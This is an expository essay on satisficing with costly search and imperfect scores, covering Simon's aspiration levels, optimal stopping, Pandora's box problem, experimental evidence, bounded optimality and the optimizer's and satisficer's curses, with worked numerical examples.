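# Satisficing with limited computation and a flawed evaluation function

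## Choosing by an imperfect score when not every option can be checked

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they cannot examine every option. In his simplest examples, the decision-maker can see how good an option is once they find it. Often, though, the decision-maker has to rely on an estimate that is partly wrong.

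Planning a delivery van's route involves both difficulties. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 of the routes that Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released for a competition in 2021. Amazon drivers completed these routes in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. The routes that competitors could study had 148 stops on average. A van can visit 148 stops in more than 10^250 orders, so no planner can check them all. The planner also needs a way to compare orders, and the usual formula adds up the estimated travel times from each stop to the next.

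When the score is total travel time, a program can find the best order of stops without checking every order individually. Total travel time is the sum of the times for each leg, and route-finding programs use that structure to rule out huge groups of orders at once. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) computed the quickest possible order for each of 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality, taking 142 seconds per route on average. The drivers' own tours were 12.9% longer, with 12,250 seconds of travel against 10,853, a difference of about 23 minutes.

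Cook and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the drivers' tours respect constraints that travel time doesn't capture. The University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through* quotes Amazon as saying that drivers know things existing route models leave out, including where parking is easy, which roads are hard to navigate and which stops go conveniently together. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that drivers strongly tend to group stops by zone and work through the zones in an organised way. The competition's organisers asked entrants to match experienced drivers' sequences, not to find the quickest tours.

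Drivers start from a tour that Amazon's software proposes and adjust it on the way, and some of their detours may be mistakes, so the 12.9% does not measure how wrong the formula is. But the case does separate the problem of having too many options to check from the problem of having a flawed formula, which usually occur together. A fast program can handle the number of options, but its formula still omits parking. Many decisions also lack the convenient structure of travel times, so the only way to learn an option's score is to evaluate that option.

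### Simon's account

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the account of rational choice then standard in economics. That account assumes that a decision-maker attaches a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, ranks all the pay-offs consistently, and knows either which outcome each action will bring or how probable each outcome is. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, in choices of any complexity.

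Simon starts by simplifying the pay-off, so that an outcome gets a 1 if it is satisfactory and a 0 if it isn't. The aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology, is the least that the decision-maker will accept. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then both score 1, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon's main answer to this objection was that the seller rarely has both offers at once. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so they need a rule for accepting. Simon proposed that when a decision-maker examines alternatives in sequence, we may assume they choose the first satisfactory one.

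Simon found that satisficing greatly reduces the search needed in chess. In the middle of a game, there are roughly 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon tried the method on two positions, looking for a line that led to a clearly won position instead of ranking all the lines, and had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each. He also pointed out that the player needs less judgement, because they only have to notice when a position has changed from, say, drawn to won, and don't need a subtle valuation of every position.

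Where does the aspiration level come from? A house seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best acceptance price, and Simon derived the equation in an appendix. He then remarked that real sellers have nothing like that information. They begin with a high price, watch the offers, and move the price up or down until they accept one. More generally, the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research, reduce the procedure to three steps:

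1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If nothing has met it within a fixed period, change the level and return to step 2.

An agent that can't revise an unreachable target has no reason ever to stop searching. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of reward and compares each option's record with a target. When no option could meet the target, the learner kept switching among them. Adjusting the target based on the results reduced the learner's losses.

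The 1955 paper describes the procedure but doesn't use the word "satisficing", which Artinger and colleagues trace to a follow-up article of 1956. In that article, Simon showed that an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by using a simple rule like this, provided the rule suited its surroundings. Artinger and colleagues also note that aspiration levels can be set for separate attributes instead of for an option as a whole. A house buyer can set one minimum for floor size and another for location, without deciding how much floor space to give up for a better location.

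The evidence on how often people choose this way is mixed. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car sales in which almost all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold, much as Simon's house seller does. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, in *A simple satisficing model*, report that two of them had earlier tested 944 possible satisficing rules against survey answers and found that only a minority of respondents fitted one. This is weak evidence against Simon, because the survey was not designed to detect satisficing and the researchers had to assume that people read the options from left to right. The case for satisficing as a good policy does not depend on how common it is.

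In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said that a planner can find either the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. The delivery van's quickest tour by estimated travel time is an optimum for a simplified world.

### Three rules for choosing

Sandorf and colleagues use the example of a visitor looking for dinner in an unfamiliar city, which helps distinguish three rules that are easy to confuse.

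*Maximising over all options* means considering every restaurant in the city and going to the best one. This requires listing and evaluating every restaurant, unless the problem has some structure, such as the structure of travel times, that makes a complete list unnecessary.

*Best-of-n* means looking at a fixed number n of restaurants and going to the one with the highest score. The visitor still maximises the score, but only among those n restaurants.

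*Taking the first option over a threshold* is satisficing in the strict sense. The threshold is Simon's aspiration level, applied to a score. The visitor walks along the street and goes into the first restaurant that meets a minimum standard.

Best-of-n fixes the amount of work and leaves the quality of the result to chance, while a threshold does the reverse. Suppose that restaurants turn up at random and that their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Looking at ten and taking the best gives a score of about 91 on average, but in roughly 35% of cases the best of the ten falls below 90. A threshold of 90 also takes ten looks on average. It never yields a score under 90, and the average accepted score is 95, but in the same 35% of cases the visitor is still walking after the tenth restaurant. Someone with a table to find before the kitchens close might reasonably prefer best-of-n.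 (A visitor can also combine the two, stopping at the first score of 90 or after ten restaurants, whichever comes sooner.)

All of these figures concern scores. Whether dinner is any good is another matter.

### Score, true value and error

The true value of an option is how good it is by the standard that the decision-maker actually cares about. The score is the number that an evaluation function, such as the travel-time formula, gives the option as a stand-in for its true value. The difference between them is the error:

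score = true value + error

A positive error means that the option looks better than it is. The equation holds for any score on the same scale as the true value, so it doesn't show where errors come from or how large they are. It becomes useful when we ask what kind of error a particular score has.

*Random error* is the part of an estimate's error that would change if someone made the estimate again, and it averages out over many estimates. The travel times in the Amazon data are averages of past journeys between two places. An average of a few journeys will be somewhat too high or too low depending on the traffic those drivers met, and including more journeys reduces this error.

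*Systematic error* stays the same however often anyone scores the option, because it comes from a feature of the option that the score handles wrongly or omits. To take an invented case, suppose that a planner cares only about the driver's total time. Route A needs 180 minutes of travel and route B needs 200, but A has a cluster of stops with nowhere to park, which costs the driver another 30 minutes of walking. Counting minutes as negative, since fewer is better, gives this:

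| | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −180 | −210 | +30 |
| Route B | −200 | −200 | 0 |

The formula puts A ahead by 20 minutes, but A is actually 10 minutes worse. Even perfect data on travel times would not correct the choice. That would take a formula that includes parking, or a person who knows the street.

In practice, random and systematic errors can be hard to tell apart. If difficult parking is scattered over the city with no pattern, the errors it causes will look like noise to anyone who compares many routes, and they may even average out to zero. They are still systematic for a repeated decision, because scoring route A again gives the same wrong answer.

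Using a threshold doesn't avoid these problems. Simon's house seller sees the actual price, so an offer that passes the test is satisfactory. A planner who accepts any route scored under 190 minutes accepts route A, but knows only that its score is under 190 minutes, not that the trip will be.

### How hard a rule selects

The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which different options are proposed before any selection by score. If a planner generates candidate routes by shuffling the stops at random, every order is equally likely, and nearly all the candidates will be terrible. If the planner asks experienced drivers instead, the base distribution is how often they would suggest each route, and it can reflect knowledge that is missing from the score. Drivers who know about the parking will seldom suggest route A, even though the formula has no term for parking.

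Selecting by score shifts probability away from the base distribution and towards high-scoring options. A little selection usually helps. For example, discarding routes that cross the city six times improves both the score and the true value. But if the planner keeps selecting, the only remaining ways to reduce estimated time may involve leaving a zone half finished and returning later, which causes parking problems and confusion that the formula omits. Overoptimisation is selecting so hard on the score that true value falls while the score still rises. It is one form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An option can turn out worse than its score without overoptimisation, since true value may still have risen, but by less than the score suggested. The Amazon routes do not show overoptimisation either, because Cook and colleagues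 compared computed travel times and nobody drove the quicker tours.

To talk about selecting harder or less hard, it helps to have a unit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a choice rule departs from the base distribution. If the base distribution gives option x the probability B(x), and the rule ends up choosing x with probability P(x), then

KL divergence = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / B(x) )

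where the sum runs over all the options that the rule might choose. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit). A rule that ignores the score and takes whatever comes first has a divergence of zero.

If only the top tenth of proposals can pass a threshold and proposals are drawn independently, accepting the first one that passes is equivalent to sampling from the base distribution restricted to that top tenth. Every option in the top tenth becomes ten times as probable as before, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is ln 10 for each of them, and the divergence from the base distribution is also ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence measures how strongly the rule selects, but not whether the selection does any good, which depends on the errors in the score.

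An agent that must evaluate options one by one therefore has to decide when to stop. Simon bases his answer on the limits of calculation and information, including the time and computation that further search takes. But the delivery planner with a fast solver can search with very little of either, and its tour may still ignore the parking. Does a flawed score give another reason to stop, even if computation were unlimited?

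## Why a limited agent stops before finding the maximum

The effect of a flawed score is easier to see once we know when an agent with an accurate score should stop searching. So we assume for now that every option's score equals its true value, and that the agent is limited only by the time, money or computation each evaluation takes.

Options multiply quickly even in everyday choices. Sandorf and colleagues built a wine survey that described each bottle by seven attributes, including country of origin (eight options), grape variety (ten) and price (35). These attributes allow 1,848,000 combinations. After the researchers removed impossible ones, such as a grape variety paired with the wrong colour of wine, 381,920 remained. A shopper who spent one minute on each would need 265 days without sleep. One more yes-or-no attribute would double the total. Sequences of chess moves and orderings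 of delivery stops multiply in the same way.

### When one more look is not worth its cost

Suppose an agent looks at options one at a time, in random order. Their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each look subtracts 0.02 from the value the agent ends up with, and the agent can always go back to an option it has already seen.

Let z be the best value found so far. The next option beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The agent should continue while this gain exceeds the cost and stop once it doesn't. The two are equal when

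(1 − z)² / 2 = 0.02

which gives z = 0.8. One option in five is worth more than 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average looks | Average value accepted | Average cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

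Setting the threshold too high loses more than setting it too low by the same amount. A threshold of 0.9 loses 0.05 compared with the best one, while a threshold of 0.7 loses less than 0.02. An agent that examined everything would do very badly, because fifty looks already subtract as much as the best possible option is worth, and 381,920 looks would subtract more than 7,600.

The best net result and the best threshold are both 0.8 because an agent that holds exactly 0.8 is indifferent between stopping and continuing, which means continuing must also be worth 0.8.

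Could two more looks be worth paying for when one is not? No, because after the next look the agent still holds at least 0.8, so a further look can't be worth more than the last one was. Lecture slides from Columbia University reach the same conclusion by working backwards from the last unexamined option to the one before it, and so on. For any distribution of values X, the threshold solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

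where c is the cost of a look and E stands for the average over the distribution. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), three economists, prove a version of this in *Search and Satisficing* for a searcher who may need several attempts to work out what an option is worth. Their threshold falls as search gets more expensive, but it doesn't depend on how many options there are. A shopper facing 40 bottles and a shopper facing 381,920 should use the same one.

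The threshold z rises as c, the amount deducted for each look, falls. In the even-spread example z = 1 − √(2c), so reducing c from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. The threshold reaches 1 only when c is zero.

The threshold also beats best-of-n here. If the agent has to fix the number of looks in advance, its best choice is six, which yields 0.857 on average, or about 0.74 after subtracting 0.12 for the looks. The threshold does better because it lets the agent stop after a lucky first look and continue after a run of bad ones.

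### Options with different costs and prospects

Even before anyone examines them, real options often differ in how easy they are to check and how likely they are to be excellent. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the best way to search among such options, a task now called Pandora's box problem. Each option is a closed box with a known opening cost and a known distribution of prizes. The agent can open as many boxes as it likes but keeps only one prize.

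Weitzman gives every box a reservation value, which is the prize in hand at which the expected gain from opening that box equals the cost of opening it. This value solves the same equation as the threshold above, using the box's cost and prize distribution. The agent opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. If all the boxes are alike, this is the simple threshold rule.

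The resulting order can be surprising. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a box with a higher average prize, a higher minimum, a lower variance and a lower cost than its rival, which the agent should nevertheless open second. To see how this can happen, imagine a company that wants one new manufacturing process and can test two designs. Testing design A costs 5 and will reveal a saving of either 50 or 70, with equal probability. Testing design B costs 10 and will reveal a saving of 200 with probability 1/5, and no saving otherwise. A looks better on every ordinary measure, since it saves 60 on average and B saves only 40. But the reservation values point the other way:

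- For A, ½ × (70 − σ) = 5, so σ = 60.
- For B, ⅕ × (200 − σ) = 10, so σ = 150.

The company should test B first, stop if it works, and otherwise test A. This yields 74 on average after costs. Testing A first and then B yields 73, because the company always pays for both tests, and stopping after A yields 55. B's average hardly matters, because a failed test of B costs 10 and leaves A available.

Weitzman's rule can be so simple because it assumes that the agent can't take a box without opening it, an assumption the economist Laura Doval singles out. In the example, the company might well adopt A untested if B fails, since even A's worse outcome beats having no new process. That raises the average to 78. When agents may take unopened boxes, ranking the boxes doesn't always give the best policy. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) notes that the right order for inspecting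 two boxes can depend on what the agent found in a third. Computing the best policy is also hard in this case, but an agent can secure at least half of the best achievable pay-off by using the better of two easy policies: following Weitzman's rule, or taking the box with the highest average prize unopened.

Even if the searcher doesn't know the distributions at first and must learn about them while searching, reservation values still give the best search for a large class of learning methods, as Adam (1999) found in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*.

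### Searching with limited time

An agent can lose out by searching longer even when search is free. In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026), an agent receives a reward in every period, much as a worker draws a salary from their current job. The agent draws a new option each period until one meets its threshold, then keeps that option until time runs out. A longer search therefore leaves fewer periods to benefit from the option it finds.

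An agent that accepts anything gets the average reward, and so does one that is never satisfied, because it makes a new random draw every period. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold for accepting a reward is finite and above the average when draws are independent and normally distributed, and they calculate other cases numerically. A two-period example shows why the threshold is above the average. A new draw in the second period has an expected value equal to the average reward, so an agent that settles for less in the first period can expect to do worse than if it had drawn again.

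With 100 periods, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, a level that only one draw in 18 reaches. The best threshold rises with more periods. As in the example with a fee, aiming too high is worse than aiming too low. Adding a per-period search fee lowers the best threshold, but it stays above the average unless the fee is so high that the agent should not search at all. Landgren and colleagues also simulated agents that judged what was attainable by looking only at peers who were doing better. These agents set unrealistic thresholds, kept searching, and did much worse.

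In that model the threshold stays fixed. If an agent has few chances and can't return to an option it has refused, it does better by lowering its threshold as the chances run out. In *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, Sin, Seon and colleagues (2021) study a game in which a player sees up to five random numbers between 0 and 150, one at a time, and keeps the first one they accept. A player who reaches the fifth number must take it and will get 75 on average, so the player should accept a fourth number only if it is above 75. A player who follows this rule will average 93.75 from the fourth number onward, so the threshold for the third number is 93.75. The same reasoning gives thresholds of about 104 for the second number and 111 for the first.

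### Do people search with thresholds?

Final choices alone can't show whether someone was satisficing, because a person who settles for a middling option may never have seen the better ones. Caplin, Dean and Martin therefore designed experiments that let them follow the search.

In a set of experiments, students at New York University chose among amounts of money, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Each round offered 10, 20 or 40 options, with three or seven operations per option. The students had seen the distribution the amounts came from, which had an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. In the first experiment, 22 students missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the best amount. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one in 65% of rounds.

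These failures could come from stopping early or from bad arithmetic. To find out which, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students. Students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and the experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a secret, randomly chosen moment. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, so the sequence of selections recorded their search. For nearly 70% of the students, more than nine out of ten switches were to a higher amount, as would be expected if they worked out the options one at a time and kept the best.

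The researchers then estimated the amount at which students stopped looking:

| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of stopping at these thresholds matched about 86% of decisions for the shorter sums and 78% for the longer ones, compared with 50% for stopping at random. A self-imposed time limit did not fit the data, because students who found a large amount early stopped quickly. Arithmetic errors did not explain the data either. When Caplin and colleagues simulated students who checked every option but made errors, the simulated students missed the best option in 44% of the hardest rounds, while the real students missed it in 81%.

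This is good evidence that people use thresholds, but not quite the optimal ones. Lower thresholds make sense for longer sums, which take more effort. But thresholds should not have risen when the number of options went from 10 to 40, because the best threshold does not depend on that number. For the shorter sums, the $9.54 threshold with 10 options would be optimal if examining each option cost about 36 cents, while the $15.54 threshold with 40 options would be optimal at about 8 cents, although the sums were equally long. Students also failed to lower their thresholds during a round, which would have been worthwhile because later selections were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a rule of thumb from everyday life, where exploring a large selection for longer helps them learn what is available.

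Sin and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave three groups of people two, five and ten chances per round. When one chance remains after the current number, all three groups face the same problem and should accept anything above 75. Their thresholds at that point averaged 79, 90 and 93.5. The researchers suggest that people with more chances expect more from the round as a whole and count anything below that expectation as a loss.

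So people sometimes hold out too long, but they may stop too early when each refusal costs money. *Effect of Modulating Activity of DLPFC and Gender on Search Behavior* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used the same problem as the worked example above, multiplied by 1,000. Numbers ranged evenly from 0 to 1,000, each draw cost 20 points, and the best threshold was 800. Before the brain stimulation that was the study's main subject, three groups of students, 49 in all, accepted numbers that averaged between 778 and 793. Because these averages are below 800, Yang and colleagues conclude that people stop too early.

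They are probably right, but the comparison greatly understates the gap. Someone who takes the first number above 800 accepts about 900 on average. If the students used a constant threshold, their averages of 778 to 793 imply a threshold of only about 556 to 586. This estimate is rough because every student saw the same pre-drawn numbers, which may not have been typical. Even so, stopping early would not have lost them many points, since a threshold of 570 nets about 740 points per round, against 800 for the best threshold.

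Evidence from shopping tasks is harder to interpret. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, notes that a satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at all of them. In one version of a wine survey, 424 people could reveal up to nine bottles by clicking, with almost no effort. In nearly 60% of choices, they took the last option they had seen while others were still hidden. But in just over half of those cases, they had revealed no wine and declined to buy, which may reflect a lack of interest in the survey. Only a little over a quarter of all choices were therefore plausible satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose among products and concluded that they stopped searching in a way that combined features of optimal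 search and satisficing.

### Is satisficing only maximising with the costs counted?

Many economists would say the stopping rule shows that satisficing is a form of maximising. On this view, an agent that stops at 0.8 is maximising value minus the resources used in search, and its aspiration level is just another name for z. A model by the economist Charles Manski, which Sandorf and colleagues summarise, fits this view. In the model, it is best to take the first option when learning about one's own preferences takes a lot of resources, to satisfice when it takes a moderate amount, and to optimise when it takes almost none.

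But Simon's house seller doesn't know enough to calculate z, and finds a price by trial and error. Landgren and colleagues likewise distinguish their optimised threshold from satisficing, which they treat as a rule of thumb. An optimiser and a satisficer may both accept the first option above 0.8, and differ only in how they arrived at 0.8. In the experiments, people's thresholds respond to effort, as the economists' account predicts, but they also respond to the number of options, which suggests a rule of thumb.

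Shinriki and colleagues argue from animal behaviour that satisficing is more than a way to optimise with less computation. Animals that are getting less food than they need tend to prefer variable sources of food, while animals that are getting enough prefer reliable ones. An animal that maximised its average intake would have no reason to switch, but one that maximised its chance of surviving the night would, because gambling is its best hope when it is heading for starvation and can only hurt once it has enough. The evidence shows that targets matter to animals, but it doesn't rule out that they are maximising something.

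A more basic difficulty is that working out the best stopping point also uses resources. Suppose that the agent in the worked example could guess a threshold of 0.7 without calculating, or calculate the best threshold, which would reduce its net result by 0.05. The better threshold would add less than 0.02 before that reduction, so the agent should guess. But it can know this only by comparing the two thresholds, which requires the calculation in question. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but that estimate also uses resources, and so does deciding whether to make it. An agent that had to justify every step of its deliberation as optimal would never begin. This is the regress objection, and it applies with more force to problems like the one with unopened boxes, where a small and realistic change makes the best policy hard to compute.

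In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program an agent runs rather than each act or each step of its deliberation. Let V(p, M, E) be how well machine M does on average when it runs program p in a class of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. V needs no separate penalty for computation, since a program that computes for too long acts too late and gets a lower V. They illustrated the idea with an automated mail sorter, which has to read an address and act before the letter has moved on.

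On this account, the regress stops because the agent doesn't have to prove that its program is the best one. A program that accepts the first option scoring above 0.7 might be bounded-optimal for a simple machine, even if the machine never calculates how much time or computation further searching would take. Whoever chose the best program for such a satisficing agent has maximised over the programs it could run.

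This moves the problem to the designer, who has to search a vast space of programs in limited time and may have to settle for one that is good enough. But the designer searches only once, while the program may make millions of decisions, and evolution or learning can also produce good programs without anyone calculating which is best. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The stricter definition is still a clear standard even where nobody can find the program that meets it. Its weakness is that it depends on E. A threshold that works well on average over a class of environments may work badly in the one the agent actually meets.

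### Taking the lesser option when comparison is free

All of these arguments concern when to stop looking. Some philosophers defend the stronger claim that it can be rational to choose an option while knowing that a better one is just as easy to get. An example would be Simon's house seller having offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at the same time and taking the $16,000.

Michael Slote is the best-known defender of this view. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he describes someone who has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full in the middle of the afternoon. They would enjoy a snack that is within reach, but they don't take it. They decline because they are content as they are, not for some other reason such as a diet or a fear of spoiling dinner. Slote thinks we would not ordinarily call this person irrational, and that anyone whose theory of rationality requires them to take the snack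 has mistaken one style of living for a requirement of reason.

Philip Pettit had already replied in 1984 to an earlier version of Slote's argument. He argued that someone who ranks one option above another has a reason to take the better one but no clear reason to take the worse one. Being good enough can't be a reason to choose the worse option over the better one, because the better one is good enough too.

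Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the examples. If the person declines the snack because they value moderation, or because they can't be bothered to unwrap it, then declining is the better option by their own standard and they are maximising. If the snack would make their afternoon better by every standard they hold, declining it starts to look odd. Slote needs a case where the snack is better overall and the person still has no reason to want it. Whether such cases exist depends on whether everything that matters to a person can go into a single ranking, and Slote's examples are perhaps more persuasive as reasons to doubt that it can.

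"Good enough" has a more natural role in ethics. The best thing a person could do for others might take all of their money and time, so it makes sense to ask for less. But when the better option requires no sacrifice, the threshold has awkward results in ethics as well. Ben Bradley, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), objects that a satisficing view permits people to step in and make an outcome worse for no reason, provided that it stays above the threshold.

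A defender could still say that people who habitually stop comparing once they have something good enough are less anxious and have more time for other things. That may be a good reason to adopt the habit, but it again depends on comparing being a burden, and we have assumed that it isn't.

If true value includes everything the decision-maker cares about, the scores are accurate and both options are available, choosing the lower-scoring option means giving something up for nothing, which is hard to justify. If the scores are uncertain, there can be a good reason to choose it. For example, a seller can have an excellent reason to take $16,000 from one buyer if another buyer, who offers $25,000, may turn out to have no money.

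## Why chosen options disappoint even when scores are unbiased

A score is unbiased if, among options of any given true value, overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. The options an agent chooses by such a score are still usually worth less, on average, than they scored. The agent takes options that score well, and an option can score well because it is good or because its error happens to be positive.

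### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They define an alternative's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 study might provide the estimates, while calculating the true values would cost millions.

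The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The agent takes the option with the highest score, which averages 0.85, but gets a value of zero. The expected disappointment (the chosen option's score minus its true value) is therefore 0.85. It grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is around 2, according to a textbook passage that the paper quotes.

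Equal true values are the worst case, because no amount of care could tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, where Δ is the gap between neighbouring options. A wider gap makes the agent more likely to pick the best option and reduces the disappointment, but by much less than they first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) explained that their simulation had contained an error, which a consultant had pointed out to them:

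| Gap Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures still circulate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the uncorrected table.

The first simulation appears to have subtracted the true value of the best option from the highest score, instead of the true value of the option the agent chose. At a gap of 1.0, the highest score averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1. But the agent chooses a worse option 27% of the time, so its choice is worth only about 0.68 on average. The full disappointment is therefore 0.54, because the highest score exceeds the best option's value by 0.22 and the agent loses another 0.32 by sometimes choosing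 a worse option.

The same split proves that the curse holds for any unbiased scores. The top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value, so the first part can't be negative on average. The second part can't be negative because no option has a higher true value than the best one. The average disappointment is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

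Errors do less harm when the options share them. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. They also consider two equally good options whose scores are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen score is too high by half that amount on average. If the two errors always match, the chosen score is right on average.

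The better-known winner's curse occurs in auctions, such as when oil companies bid for a tract of land. The winner is often the company whose experts most overestimated the tract's value. Thaler (1988) distinguishes two versions: the winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or may make a profit, but a smaller one than its experts expected. The optimizer's curse resembles the milder version, but it can occur without rival bidders.

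### The satisficer's curse

This disappointment can also occur without rival options. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) points out that an agent who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will, on average, overvalue it. Marks recalls in *Robert Marks' miscellaneous papers* that he first wrote up the argument in 2008, believing that disappointing performance had a simpler explanation than over-optimistic expectations.

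Suppose an agent examines options that are all worth zero, with the same unit errors as before, and accepts the first one that scores above 1. The accepted score averages 1.53, all of it error. This is nearly twice the average disappointment from choosing the best of three, even though the agent never compares options. More generally, among options with the same true value, only those with larger errors pass a threshold, so the average error of accepted options is above zero.

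Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. One way to see why is to treat the second-highest score in a group as a threshold that the highest score has passed.

### A threshold compared with best-of-100

An agent that wants to avoid disappointment might still prefer an option that passes a modest threshold to the highest-scoring of many options. To see how much true value it would give up, suppose that true values vary as well as errors, that the two are independent, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

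The variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. True value and error have the same distribution, so an option that scores s is worth s/2 on average.

Now set the threshold one standard deviation above the average score, at 1.41. About 16% of options pass. The average of a normal variable, given that it lies more than one standard deviation above its mean, is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the area beyond it:

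0.2420 / 0.1587 = 1.525 standard deviations

The average accepted score is therefore 1.525 × 1.414 = 2.16, and the average true value is 1.08. For best-of-100, the highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen option's average score is 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55 and its average true value is 1.77.

| Rule | Average looks | Average score | Average true value | Disappointment |
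|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 6 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First above 1.41 | 6.3 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| First above 3.29 | 100 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The satisficer with the threshold of 1.41 is less disappointed than the agent that takes the best of 100, but it gets about 0.7 less true value. An agent that cared only about avoiding disappointment would take the first option it saw and average zero true value. Using a threshold does not in itself reduce disappointment. For roughly the same number of looks, the threshold rules in the table lead to slightly more disappointment than best-of-n, but also to more true value.

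The optimizer's curse alone is therefore no reason to satisfice. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes a similar point in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July. He writes that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimizer decides badly. In 2007 he and two colleagues studied plans that cover many possible situations, with a choice between two actions in each. It is sensible to pick the better-looking action every time, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole plan, because each estimate is biased upward and averaging doesn't cancel the excess.

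The effort of searching could still favour the threshold of 1.41. Best-of-100 needs about 94 more looks to gain 0.7, so it isn't worthwhile if each look reduces the payoff by more than about 0.007. But this is the usual argument for stopping early, and it would apply to accurate scores too. Artinger and colleagues likewise conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where the probabilities are known, as they are here. The result also depends on the normal distribution, because with heavy-tailed errors a higher score can come with a lower true value.

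### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about true value instead of taking it at face value. The agent starts with a prior, which is a distribution of how good options of this kind tend to be, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the score. When true values and errors are normal and independent across options, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

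corrected estimate = α × score + (1 − α) × prior average

α = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

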